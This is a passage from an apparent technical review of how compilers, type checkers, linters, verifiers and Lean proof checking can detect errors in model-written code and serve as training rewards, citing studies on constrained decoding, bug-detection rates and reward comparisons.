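Mündler and colleagues built a checker for unfinished TypeScript programs. As the model writes, the checker tracks the variables in use, their types, and the type required at the current position. In one example, the program has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. The model cannot move on to the next argument, because the first would have the wrong type, but it can still extend the expression. To see whether an extension could give a string, the checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that lead from one type to another. From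 a number, `.toString` leads to a function, and calling that function gives a string, so the argument can still be completed validly as `num.toString()`.

Type-constrained decoding uses this checker to test, after the model samples each token, whether a valid program can still follow. If not, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and samples again. In a test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the first token sampled passed 99.4% of the time.

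Across six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method removed 75% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP when the models wrote or translated programs. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms for writing and 5.0% for translation. It rose by 37% when the models repaired programs that did not compile, a task they were worse at to begin with.

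The dead end suits left-to-right generation because a penalty there falls on the token that made it impossible to finish with a valid program. Finding that token also doesn't require guessing what the programmer intended, unlike finding the repair line.

But a valid ending can be possible and still very unlikely. If a model that begins the loop in `mean_positive` without first writing `count = 0` usually ends in an error, it loses most of its chance of avoiding one at the `for` line. RLCF's value function could put the blame there. A penalty on the later line where a valid ending becomes impossible would miss that choice.

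Blocking the dead end can also leave the model with only bad options. If the decoder forbids `+=` after `count`, the model might write `count = 1`. A strict checker will then reject `return total / count`, because `count` has no value if every number is negative. The model might instead write `return total / len(xs)`, which passes the check but returns 2.0 instead of 4.0 on `[4, -2]`.

Mündler and colleagues observed a more extreme case when CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The decoder steered it to `.toString`, and the model kept adding string operations without finishing the program. Loops like this explain many of the remaining compilation errors, since an unfinished program does not compile.

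### Compiler messages while the model writes

*Generative Compilation* lets the model rewrite earlier lines when the compiler finds an error in an unfinished Rust program. A tool closes the program's open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and passes the result to the standard compiler. If there is an error, generation stops and the model receives its unfinished program with the error message. The model can then make `tag` a copy in line 1, whereas constrained decoding could only forbid the dot in line 3.

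In a language with sufficiently rich type rules, no program can identify every dead end exactly, so a checker must either miss some dead ends or reject some beginnings that could be completed. Constrained decoding must not miss any, because it cannot take back a token. *Generative Compilation* instead aims never to reject a beginning that has a valid completion, so it detects some dead ends late. For example, it does not immediately reject a call to an unknown function, because the definition may come later in the file. The paper proves this property for a small model of Rust and argues informally that it holds for the full language.

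The researchers tested seven language models, from Qwen 3.5 9B to Claude Opus 4.8, on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing short programs that used recently changed library functions. The table gives averages over all models and both tasks.

| Compiler feedback | Does not compile | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| After generation | 20.7% | 59.5% |
| During and after generation | 13.1% | 63.0% |

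Most of the improvement came from ordinary feedback on finished programs. Adding feedback during generation made another 7.6% of programs compile, but only another 3.5% passed the tests. Two of the 14 combinations of model and task account for two thirds of the gain in passing tests. GLM 5.2 rose from 53.3% to 71.7% on the changed libraries, and Kimi K2.7 rose from 39.9% to 53.9% on translation. The other twelve gained 1.3 points on average, and three of them got worse.

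To see how early the tool detects errors, the researchers fed it 961 faulty files piece by piece. The tool reported an error a median of three lines after the line where the compiler reports its first error in the finished file. Checking each function once it was complete gave a median delay of 14 lines, and waiting for the whole file gave 89.

The average delay was 27.7 lines because the tool detected some errors very late. In the slowest quarter of cases, 90.5% of the errors involved something undefined, such as an unknown name or a missing method. Likewise, the missing declaration of `count` in the Java version of `mean_positive` cannot be confirmed as an error until the class is complete, because the class could still declare `count` as a field below the method.

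The three-line figure measures the distance to the line the compiler reports, not to the line that caused the error. In the `tag` example, the earliest possible warning comes one line after the reported line but two lines after the line that needs repair. A short delay means the early warning is placed almost as well as an ordinary compiler message, and the studies of student programs suggest that this is often not good enough.

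Early checking also shortens error reports. Reports on finished programs averaged 13.8 diagnostics, compared with 5.5 for reports that included checks during generation, because one early mistake can cause many later errors. A reward that penalized every reported line in a finished program would therefore often penalize the consequences of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. RLCF avoids this by cutting the program at the first error.

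### Learned filters and diffusion models

In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) check for the errors a particular model makes instead of building a checker for a whole language. They have the model write 500 TypeScript solutions and sort the failures by type of compiler error. Another language model then writes short Python functions, called prefix filters, that recognize each kind of failure from the beginning of a program. The researchers keep a filter only if it catches failures and almost never rejects valid programs from the same model. One filter for Qwen2.5-14B catches attempts to change a constant, and one for Qwen2.5-1.5B catches `import` statements inside a solution. When a filter matches, the decoder abandons the program and starts again.

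A filter can reject a program before it reaches a dead end, the point where no valid continuation remains. When Qwen2.5-1.5B begins a solution with blank space, it almost always leaves the function empty, which fails to compile. Valid code could still follow the blank space, but this model practically never writes it, so a filter rejects the program at once. The filter therefore works more like a value function than an exact test for dead ends.

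The TypeScript filters caught 99.3% of the failing programs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and three filters alone caught 75.2%. But for Gemma 3 12B, they caught only 4.0%. Filters may also work poorly on models other than the one they came from. For MLIR, a language used inside compilers, filters caught 69.4% of their own model's failures but only 24.4% of other models' failures. Further training that changes a model's mistakes would presumably make its filters less useful too.

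Diffusion models refine all parts of a program at once, so the concept of a dead end does not apply to them. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) run a static security analyzer on the model's draft at several points during generation. They map each finding to the surrounding syntax and to code connected with it by data flow, then mask those tokens for the model to rewrite. If code is missing, they insert more masked positions. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether programs work and are secure, 34.3% met both requirements, compared with 12.0% for an earlier diffusion method.

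A similar method could open a gap after `total = 0` in `mean_positive` and let the model fill in `count = 0`. The analyzer would still have to locate the repair there rather than at the line where `count` first causes an error.

### What is left for a reward to teach

If a decoder can block static errors, or a compiler can help the model correct them as it writes, there is less reason to train against them. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they cannot make it worse at other tasks. Some errors are also easier to handle during generation. If a library function changes after training, the model can learn from a compiler message that the old arguments no longer work.

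These methods, however, slow down the generation of every program. Type-constrained decoding made generation 39% slower on HumanEval and 52% slower on MBPP, though a faster implementation could reduce this. In the Rust experiments, generation with feedback both during and after it took 170% more time than generation without feedback. Feedback only after generation took even longer, because models kept finishing programs that could not compile. A model that had learned to avoid the errors would need fewer corrections.

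Constrained decoding is also unavailable in many settings because it needs a special checker for each language and the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. Mündler and colleagues' checker covers only part of TypeScript. *Generative Compilation* needs neither token probabilities nor a new type checker, but someone still has to write rules for completing unfinished programs in each language.

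The best argument for training is that it can change decisions made long before the error. A decoder acts only when the program is about to become invalid. Training can make the model more likely to write `count = 0` before the loop, or to choose `StringBuilder` in the declaration, and so avoid being left with only bad options later. This requires the training signal to reach lines before the reported one, as it can in RLCF and SDPO.

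Diagnostics from early checking could also serve as a training signal, which *Generative Compilation* suggests but does not test. A checker for unfinished programs could find the token that made a valid program impossible and test which of the model's other likely tokens would have kept the program valid. Training could then make those tokens more probable. But in `mean_positive`, the valid alternative to `count += 1` might be `count = 1`, which does not count anything. The model would still need tests or correct solutions to learn that `count += 1` was right and a different line was missing.

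## How much of a program's correctness can a static check see?

Compilers and linters don't flag the `>=` in `mean_positive` because they check code against the rules of the language, not against the task. Line 4 would be correct as written if the task were to average the non-negative numbers.

A different limit applies even when somebody has stated precisely what a tool should look for.

### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

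For a class of errors such as division by zero, let $B$ be the set of programs that can make such an error and $F$ the set of programs that a tool flags. The tool is sound if $B\subseteq F$, meaning it misses no program in $B$, and complete if $F\subseteq B$, meaning it raises no false positives. Xie, Naik and colleagues define soundness this way in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, always relative to a class of errors. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tool can be sound by flagging every program or complete by flagging none.

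Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, rules out having both in general. It concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and it shows that no algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program. Division by zero shows why:

```python
def probe():
    p()
    return 1 / 0
```

Suppose the program `p` contains no division and cannot crash. Then `probe` divides by zero if and only if `p` eventually finishes. A perfect checker for division by zero could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

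Tool designers have to choose whether to accept false positives or missed errors. Pylint's rule about possibly unassigned variables accepts false positives, such as the one on the repeated `if guarded():`, to catch real errors. Many tools accept both. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, every practical whole-program analyzer that aims to be precise and work on large programs is unsound. Xie and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off among missed errors, computing time, and the time users waste on false positives. C and C++ had deliberately unsound type systems because sound ones seemed too slow and inconvenient in the 1980s.

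For training, the right trade-off between false positives and missed errors depends on how the signal is used. A false positive penalizes correct code every time the model writes the same pattern. A missed error leaves a faulty line without a penalty, which does little harm if tests also contribute to the reward, but a lot if the absence of a message counts as approval. So a tool used only to penalize lines should be close to complete, while one used to approve them would have to be sound, and even then its approval would cover only one class of errors.

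The `>=` goes unreported because nobody has written a rule that line 4 must contain `>`. Such a rule would be trivial to check, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle here. Studies of real bugs suggest that missing rules are a bigger problem than undecidability.

### What static tools find in human code

Several studies have taken code from just before developers fixed a bug and checked whether a tool would have reported the problem. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) did this for JavaScript, and *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did it for Python. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested bug finders for Java in the same way.

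| Study | Bugs examined | Tools | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 400 from 398 JavaScript projects | Flow and TypeScript | 60 each (15.0%) |
| Khan and colleagues | 400 from 210 Python projects | mypy | 43 (10.8%) |
| Habib and Pradel | 594 from 15 Java projects | Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs together | 27 (4.5%) |

Types are optional in JavaScript and Python, so the researchers first had to add them. Gao and colleagues read each bug report and its fix, annotated the code that the fix had changed, and ran both type checkers. In their example, a function meant to add two numbers receives 3 and the string `"0"`, which JavaScript joins into `"30"`. Once the parameters are annotated as `number`, both checkers report the call as an error.

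Of the bugs that neither checker could catch, 78% were failures to implement the specification. In many others, a string had the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address. The results also depend on the checker's rules. TypeScript 2.0, which introduced a strict check for missing values, caught 22 bugs that version 1.8 had missed, an increase of 58%.

Some of the 400 issues in Khan and colleagues' sample were requests for improvements. Of the 219 corrections, mypy would have caught 33, or 15%, the same share as in JavaScript. The most common kind it caught was code that did not allow for a value being `None`. One project, Ansible, supplied 101 of the 400 issues, so the sample is less varied than the number of projects suggests.

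These figures could be biased in either direction. The annotators knew where each bug was, which helped the type checkers. But the bugs had survived testing and review, and developers presumably fix many type errors before anyone else sees the code. Gao and colleagues regard 15% as an underestimate for this reason.

The Java figure is lower partly because every program in the sample had already passed Java's own type checks. Habib and Pradel also counted more strictly than earlier researchers, who had treated any warning on a line changed by the fix as a detection and reported rates of 50% to 95%. One tool flagged up to 57% of all lines, so many of those matches were coincidences. Habib and Pradel collected warnings that were on a changed line or disappeared after the fix, then read all 153 candidates by hand. In one case, a multiplication method did not check that its argument was in range,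 but the tool's warning there was about a missing `@Override` annotation. A line-level penalty would have hit the faulty method for an unrelated reason, and the model could have avoided it by adding the annotation.

The tools issued 5,247 warnings, 4,402 of them from Error Prone, which RLCF uses alongside the Java compiler. These counts do not give a false-positive rate, since many warnings may point to real weaknesses outside the 594 bugs. Habib and Pradel also examined 20 of the missed bugs and found that 14 were specific to the application, for example because a programmer had forgotten a special case or because it was hard to tell whether the behaviour was intended.

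Better rules could raise these rates. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) summarizes research by Mehrpour and LaToza, who turned problems found in manual code review into rules and estimated that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of all bugs. But such rules would include what the reviewers knew about the code's purpose, so somebody would have to write them for each project before using them as a reward. That would lose much of the advantage over writing tests.

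A type checker has much less information about a Python program without annotations. *How Well Static Type Checkers Work with Gradual Typing* ran mypy, Pyright and Pytype on 40 type-related bugs. Together, the checkers found 14 bugs before the researchers added annotations and 29 afterwards. Rak-amnouykit (2020), in *Python 3 Types in the Wild*, found that mypy and Pytype often report different errors and that both raise false positives. Rewards based on different checkers could therefore rank the same programs differently.

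The effect of type checking on the total number of bugs is less clear. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner, 2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub and found that the TypeScript applications were no less prone to bugs, and that their bugs took over a day longer to fix on average. Teams may choose TypeScript for harder projects, though, which could hide a benefit from types.

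### How model-written code fails

A program sampled during training is a first draft, so it should contain more of the errors that static tools catch than code in a public repository, which has usually passed a compiler and some tests. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 first drafts that either failed to compile or crashed during testing. Seven models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-oss-120B, wrote them for 1,651 contest problems.

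| Language | Failed to compile | Crashed during testing | Compile failures as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 | 46% |
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 | 57% |
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 | 64% |
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 | 68% |

Rust produced more than three times as many compile failures as Java, because its compiler enforces stricter rules. The counts include some second and third attempts after a failure, so they probably exaggerate the differences between languages. Even the largest models left out imports, used undeclared variables and confused types. Nogueira and colleagues did not include programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer, so we cannot tell from their data what share of all failures a compiler would catch.

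Two other papers give a fuller breakdown. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a Claude model on problems in Python. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested recent models, such as Gemini-3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and several weaker ones. In each pair of problems it used, one had a known efficient algorithm and the other was NP-complete, which means no efficient general algorithm is known. Other language models had rewritten the problems to make them harder.

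| Failures of | Did not compile or crashed | Wrong answer | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Claude | 29.6% | 69.6% | 0.9% |
| 2026 mix of models, efficiently solvable problems | 23.2% | 46.6% | 30.2% |
| 2026 mix of models, NP-complete problems | 44.1% | 33.2% | 22.7% |

Wrong answers and timeouts, which ordinary static checks do not report, make up between 56% and 92% of failures. A static check would also miss many crashes. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, 27.1% of crashes happened because the program misread the input format, which the task defines. Syntax and indentation errors caused 46.5% of crashes. If that share was similar for both kinds of problem, a parser could have caught about 11% of all failures on the efficiently solvable problems and 21% on the NP-complete ones.

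Many of these syntax errors arose because the model's output broke off before the program was complete or because explanatory prose ended up inside the code. Claude's 31 compile errors, compared with 6 for GPT-4o, likewise seem to come from formatting problems after long reasoning. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made unusually many compile errors in C++, and its count includes answers that contained no code. A parser detects all these failures, but the line it reports is of little use for placing a penalty. The penalty would fall on the first word of a stray sentence, when the model's mistake was to write too much before the program or to put the prose in the wrong place.

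Results conflict on which kind of failure is most common. In *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends LiveCodeBench to more programming languages, wrong answers were the most common failure for almost every model and language. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), compile errors were the most common for every open model tested. The two papers used different models and problems, which may explain the disagreement. But *Beyond Pass Rate* also found that stronger models tended to have a smaller share of compile errors and a larger share of crashes or wrong answers, and *Multi-LCB* found that larger models rarely fail at the basic structure of a program. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that locating logical mistakes becomes more important as models improve.

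The trend has exceptions. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, the weakest models failed mainly with wrong answers, while the strongest failed with a mix of wrong answers and crashes. A weak model can write a short program that compiles without errors but has little to do with the problem.

When code fails to compile, the cause is usually a type error rather than a syntax error. In Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript experiments, 94% of compile errors were type errors, and syntax errors caused only 3.5% of all functional failures. A reward that only checked whether the program parses would have penalized very few of those failures.

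### What a successful check reveals as models improve

A program that does not compile cannot pass its tests. So if a share $q$ of a model's programs compile and a share $p$ pass the tests, then

$$P(\text{passes tests}\mid\text{compiles})=\frac{p}{q}.$$

If a fraction $q$ of programs compile, knowing that a program compiles multiplies the estimated chance that it is correct by $1/q$. That chance doubles if half of the programs compile, and rises by about 1% if 99% do. The table applies the formula to three small models that *SecureCodeRL* tested on Python contest problems, where the check is whether the program parses. The last row uses the average for the seven models in *Generative Compilation* when they wrote Rust without feedback.

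| Model and language | Passes the static check | Passes the tests | Passes the tests, if it passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B, Python | 20.2% | 1.3% | 6% |
| CodeLlama-7B, Python | 48.9% | 7.6% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, Python | 83.4% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Seven newer models, Rust | 34.1% | 26.4% | 77% |

A Python program from one of the small models that parses is still very likely to be wrong, but about three quarters of the Rust programs that compiled were correct. Rust's strict compiler explains only part of this difference, because the models that wrote the Rust were far stronger and half of their tasks were translations from C, where the original code determines what the program should do. Still, the comparison shows that most of a capable model's failures can be compile errors, which makes those errors a useful target for training in such cases.

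*SecureCodeRL* also ran Bandit, a security linter for Python, on the small models' programs. Bandit found no problems in 99.7% of the programs from StarCoder2-7B, which solved 1.3% of the problems it was given. DeepSeek-6.7B solved eleven times as many and had the lowest share of programs without warnings, 96.3%. A model that writes little working code has few chances to write the risky calls Bandit looks for.

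High compile rates also weaken the training signal in GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group. If the reward depends only on compilation, each task has eight samples, and every program has a 99% chance of compiling, only about 8% of groups contain both successes and failures. At the Rust experiment's compile rate of 34.1%, 96% would. Real compile rates vary from task to task, so the actual shares of mixed groups would be lower, but a reward for compiling still loses most of its effect once almost all of the model's programs compile.

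Compile errors remain useful where models still make them often, for example when the model is small, when it writes Rust or a language with little training data, or when it uses a library that changed after its training. For a strong model writing ordinary Python, training on syntax errors would mostly correct formatting.

Static checks can also help even when nearly every program compiles, because they examine code that the tests never run. If no test enters an error-handling branch, an undefined name there causes no failure and StepCoder's mask would exclude the branch from training, but a linter still reports the name. Nogueira and colleagues found that model-written code often omits input checks and protections against memory errors. Contest tests rarely include the hostile input that would expose these omissions, so a security analyzer can add information even about programs that pass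 every test.

### From ordinary types to contracts

Stricter languages let programmers state more of their intent, so a checker can verify more. Xie and colleagues predicted that most sound tools would rely on annotations, because a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into one a computer can solve quickly. The table shows what each successive level of checking would establish about `mean_positive`.

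| Level | What passing the check establishes | Does it report `>=`? |
|---|---|---|
| Python without types | The text follows the grammar | No |
| Ordinary types | Numbers are used as numbers, apart from gaps in the type system | No |
| Ownership types, as in Rust | The code also cannot use memory after freeing it | No |
| Contracts, as in Dafny or Verus | The result meets a stated condition for every permitted input | Yes, if the condition says "positive" |
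| Proofs in Lean | A stated theorem is true | Yes, if the theorem says "positive" |

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, a programmer can attach a contract to a function, with a precondition that callers must satisfy and a postcondition that the function must guarantee. For `mean_positive`, the precondition could be that the list contains at least one positive number. If $r$ is the result and $k$ is the number of positive elements, the postcondition could be

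$$r\cdot k=\sum_{x_i>0}x_i.$$

On `[4, 0]`, $k$ is 1 and the sum is 4, so $r$ must be 4, but the faulty program returns 2. The verifier has to prove, without running the program, that the postcondition holds for all permitted lists of any length.

To do that, the verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass. Here the invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the positive elements read so far and `count` equals how many there were. The verifier checks that both parts hold at the start, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition at the end. With `>=`, the second check fails. If the next element is 0, adding it leaves `total` correct, but `count` rises by one although no positive element was read. The verifier reports that the loop might not preserve the part about `count`. This static diagnostic is close to the faulty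 line and identifies a mistake that no compiler or linter in the earlier sections could report.

Verification can fail even when the program is correct. If the programmer leaves out the invariant, the verifier rejects the correct version too, because it cannot deduce what the loop has achieved. The automated prover may also run out of time. Verifiers of this kind are designed to be sound but not complete. Using their results as a reward would therefore sometimes penalize correct code, and the line at fault might be in the invariant instead of the program.

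The contract can also be wrong. If its author writes $x_i\ge 0$ instead of $x_i>0$, the verifier accepts the program with `>=` and rejects the one with `>`. The precondition excludes lists such as `[-2]`, so the verified function may still crash on them, even if the person who requested it expected zero.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, described in Anthropic's "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale". Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on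 any input up to a set size. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible inputs. But the proof does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a library can be free of memory errors and still compute the wrong result.

### Step labels from Lean's first error

Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which users can write a theorem together with its proof. A proof is usually a sequence of commands called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones. Lean accepts a tactic only if proving the new goals would be enough to prove the old one. It can therefore confirm that an individual step is logically valid, which ordinary compilers can't do.

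*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) labels steps without human graders by using the position of the first error that Lean reports. Steps before that position count as correct. A model can then learn from these labels to judge individual steps, whereas a pass or fail result applies only to the whole proof.

A valid step can still be a bad one, however. The following proof should show that every integer is either positive or at most zero:

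```lean
theorem sign (x : Int) : x > 0 ∨ x ≤ 0 := by
  left
  omega
```

The tactic `left` commits the proof to the first alternative, `x > 0`. Lean accepts this because proving `x > 0` would prove the theorem. But `x > 0` is false for many integers, so `omega`, which solves simple arithmetic goals, reports an error. Labels based on the first error would mark `left` as correct and `omega` as wrong. Yet deleting `left` fixes the proof, because `omega` can then prove the whole statement. As with type errors, the line that reports the error is not the line that needs repair, although here the earlier line broke no rule.

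The first error also doesn't reveal much about the steps after it, because Lean usually abandons the rest of the affected block. Those steps may be sound but unchecked. Labelling them all as wrong would repeat the problem of whole-program rewards on a smaller scale. Leaving them out, as RLCF does with code after the first compile error, avoids unjustified penalties.

Autoformalization translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. Lean can check the resulting statement and its proof, but not whether the statement matches the original mathematics. If a model translated "the mean of the positive numbers" using `x ≥ 0` instead of `x > 0`, the statement would still compile, and every step in a valid proof of it would be labelled correct.

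## Can a static score replace running the tests?

If a model's programs almost never pass a test, even a check that detects few mistakes could be a better training reward than tests. Ouyang and colleagues examined this by training two diffusion models with about 7 billion parameters each, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, on five rewards separately. Only one of the rewards required running the program.

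### Five rewards

| Reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the answer contains code that a script can extract, otherwise 0 |
| Parsing | 1 if the extracted code parses, otherwise 0 |
| Pylint | Pylint's overall score (0 to 10), divided by 10 |
| Similarity | 0.3 × similarity of the text + 0.7 × similarity of the syntax tree, compared with a reference solution |
| Tests | Share of unit tests passed |

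The text part of the similarity reward compares sequences of one to three tokens. The tree part compares how often each kind of syntax element occurs, which elements contain which, and how deep the tree is. Using `>=` instead of `>` changes only a few of these counts, so `mean_positive` would score close to 1 even with the wrong comparison.

Pylint runs only on programs that parse, because its analysis of malformed code is unreliable. By default, it scores a program with $S$ statements as

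$$10-10\cdot\frac{5E+W+R+C}{S},$$

with a minimum of 0. Here $E$ is the number of errors, $W$ of warnings, $R$ of suggestions for restructuring, and $C$ of breaches of convention. One such breach is a missing docstring, the short description that Pylint expects at the top of a file or function. The table applies the default formula to `mean_positive`, assuming that Pylint reports a single error for `count` and nothing else except missing docstrings. Every test list contains a zero and a positive number.

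| Variant of `mean_positive` | Test reward | Pylint reward |
|---|---|---|
| As first printed, without docstrings | 0 | 0 |
| `count = 0` added, `>=` remains | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, with two docstrings | 0 | 1.00 |
| Correct, without docstrings | 1 | 0.75 |

The wrong program in the third row earns a higher Pylint reward than the correct one in the fourth.

### The comparison

The training problems came from AceCode, a collection of about 87,000 problems with machine-written tests. It also records how often an existing model solved each problem, and Ouyang and colleagues used these pass rates to divide the problems into easy, medium and hard sets. DiffuCoder's main results come from the hard set. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs, and a variant of GRPO compared their rewards.

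To evaluate the trained models, Ouyang and colleagues sampled three programs per problem and counted the problem as solved only if all three passed every test. Under this strict rule, a model whose programs each had an independent 80% chance of passing would solve only 51% of problems. However, the published figures don't quite fit the rule. The paper reports 53.9% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, but solving 88 gives 53.7% and solving 89 gives 54.3%. The reported score does match 265 of the 492 sampled programs passing, so the scores are probably the average share of programs that passed.

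| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Parsing | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

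For DiffuCoder, Pylint gave the best result on all three benchmarks. It beat tests by about 22 problems on HumanEval, but its leads on MBPP and LiveCodeBench are small enough to be due to chance. Parsing alone did much worse, especially on LiveCodeBench, where it scored about half as much as tests. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that parsing alone encouraged valid but wrong code.

Dream-Coder's results give much less reason to prefer Pylint. Pylint came first only on HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, it barely beat tests and was only about half as good as the format reward.

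Leaving out the tests also saved little time. A rollout, the step in which the model generates programs and receives their rewards, took 26.5 seconds with Pylint and 29.3 seconds with tests. Generating the programs evidently took most of that time.

### When every program fails

Ouyang and colleagues attribute Pylint's advantage to the shortage of successful programs on hard problems. If each program has a 1% chance of passing at least one test, then in about 90% of groups of ten, every program scores zero, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. DiffuCoder's average test reward stayed near zero throughout training, which fits their explanation.

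The Pylint score still varies among failing programs. Suppose the model samples the first three variants in the table above. The test reward gives all of them an advantage of zero, while Pylint gives −0.58, +0.17 and +0.42 (without dividing by the spread). The model learns to write `count = 0`, which is useful, but also to write docstrings, which don't help it pass tests. If the correct program is added to the group, it gets a Pylint advantage of +0.13, while the wrong program with docstrings gets +0.38. A dense reward produces an update for almost every problem, but some of those updates favour the wrong program.

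The paper's introduction describes the test reward as 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, but its formula gives credit for each test passed. The reward in the formula is less sparse, because programs that fail some tests can still earn different rewards if they pass different numbers of tests.

If training with the test reward suffers from a lack of successes, making success more common should improve the results. Revealing a random quarter of the reference solution's tokens during training raised DiffuCoder's scores with the test reward to 68.1% on HumanEval and 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, both slightly higher than its scores with the Pylint reward and no revealed tokens. But revealing a random half of the tokens brought HumanEval back down to 54.5%, so the evidence that a lack of successes is the problem is shaky.

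The easy problems are another check on this explanation, because programs pass more often there. Pylint was no longer the best single reward for HumanEval, as expected if the explanation is right. But similarity to a reference came first, with 63.2%, and the explanation doesn't account for tests still doing worse than that.

*SecureCodeRL* also addresses the problem that too few programs pass, but it keeps the tests. It uses staged rewards and lowers the reward of passing programs when a security analyzer finds problems in them. This use of static analysis seems safer, because a clean report cannot make up for a wrong answer.

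### What the format reward reveals

The format reward checks only whether the answer contains code, but DiffuCoder trained with it scored 65.2% on HumanEval, 11.3 points higher than with tests as the reward. Pylint beat tests by 13.2 points, which leaves only 1.9 points, or about three problems, that could be due to anything Pylint found in the code. Pylint's lead over the format reward is larger on MBPP, at 4.0 points, so the Pylint score may have contributed something there.

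The format result also conflicts with the explanation based on scarce successes. DiffuCoder's format reward rose to nearly 1 early in training. After that, almost all ten programs in a group earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from it. If the test reward was also nearly constant, both versions of the model should have stayed close to their starting point. But they ended up 11.3 points apart on HumanEval, so at least one of them must have changed considerably for some other reason.

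The parsing reward makes the results look even less stable. When Ouyang and colleagues included it in mixtures of rewards, it also levelled off early. Yet parsing alone left DiffuCoder 13.2 points below the format reward on HumanEval, the same gap as between Pylint and tests. Parsing may have been harmful in itself, but random variation between training runs could also produce a gap this large. All runs used the same random seed, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

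They also don't report how the models scored before reinforcement learning. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) lists DiffuCoder at 72.0% on HumanEval at that stage, higher than any of its five scores in the table. The two evaluations used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it raises the possibility that training on tests made the model worse and that training on Pylint's score only did less harm.

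Test rewards don't always have this effect on DiffuCoder. Apple's original recipe, in *DiffuCoder* (2025), combines a test reward with a format reward on hard AceCode problems. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) gives the resulting model's HumanEval score as 73.2%, slightly above the 72.0% before training. Ouyang and colleagues used Apple's training software and combined the same two kinds of reward, but DiffuCoder scored only 48.0%. Something in their training or evaluation probably put the test reward at a disadvantage.

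The prompt is one possible cause. Under the template printed in their paper, the model must read data with `input()` and show its result with `print()`, whereas HumanEval's tests call a function and check what it returns. If the same template was used for HumanEval, a model that followed it more closely would score lower without having become worse at programming. Another result is consistent with this explanation. With the Pylint reward, revealing a random three quarters of the solution's tokens cut the HumanEval score from 67.1% to 32.1%, while the LiveCodeBench score rose from 15.5% to 16.2%.

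### Gains from coin flips

A reward can improve a benchmark score even if it contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
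| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Most of these gains seem to come from the model's existing habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more, even when the reward was uninformative.

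In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the limit that GRPO, like PPO, places on changes in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, training stops rewarding increases in a token's probability from 10% once it reaches 12%. A token that starts at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. The model's common habits can therefore grow more than its rare ones, so the effects of random rewards don't fully cancel out.

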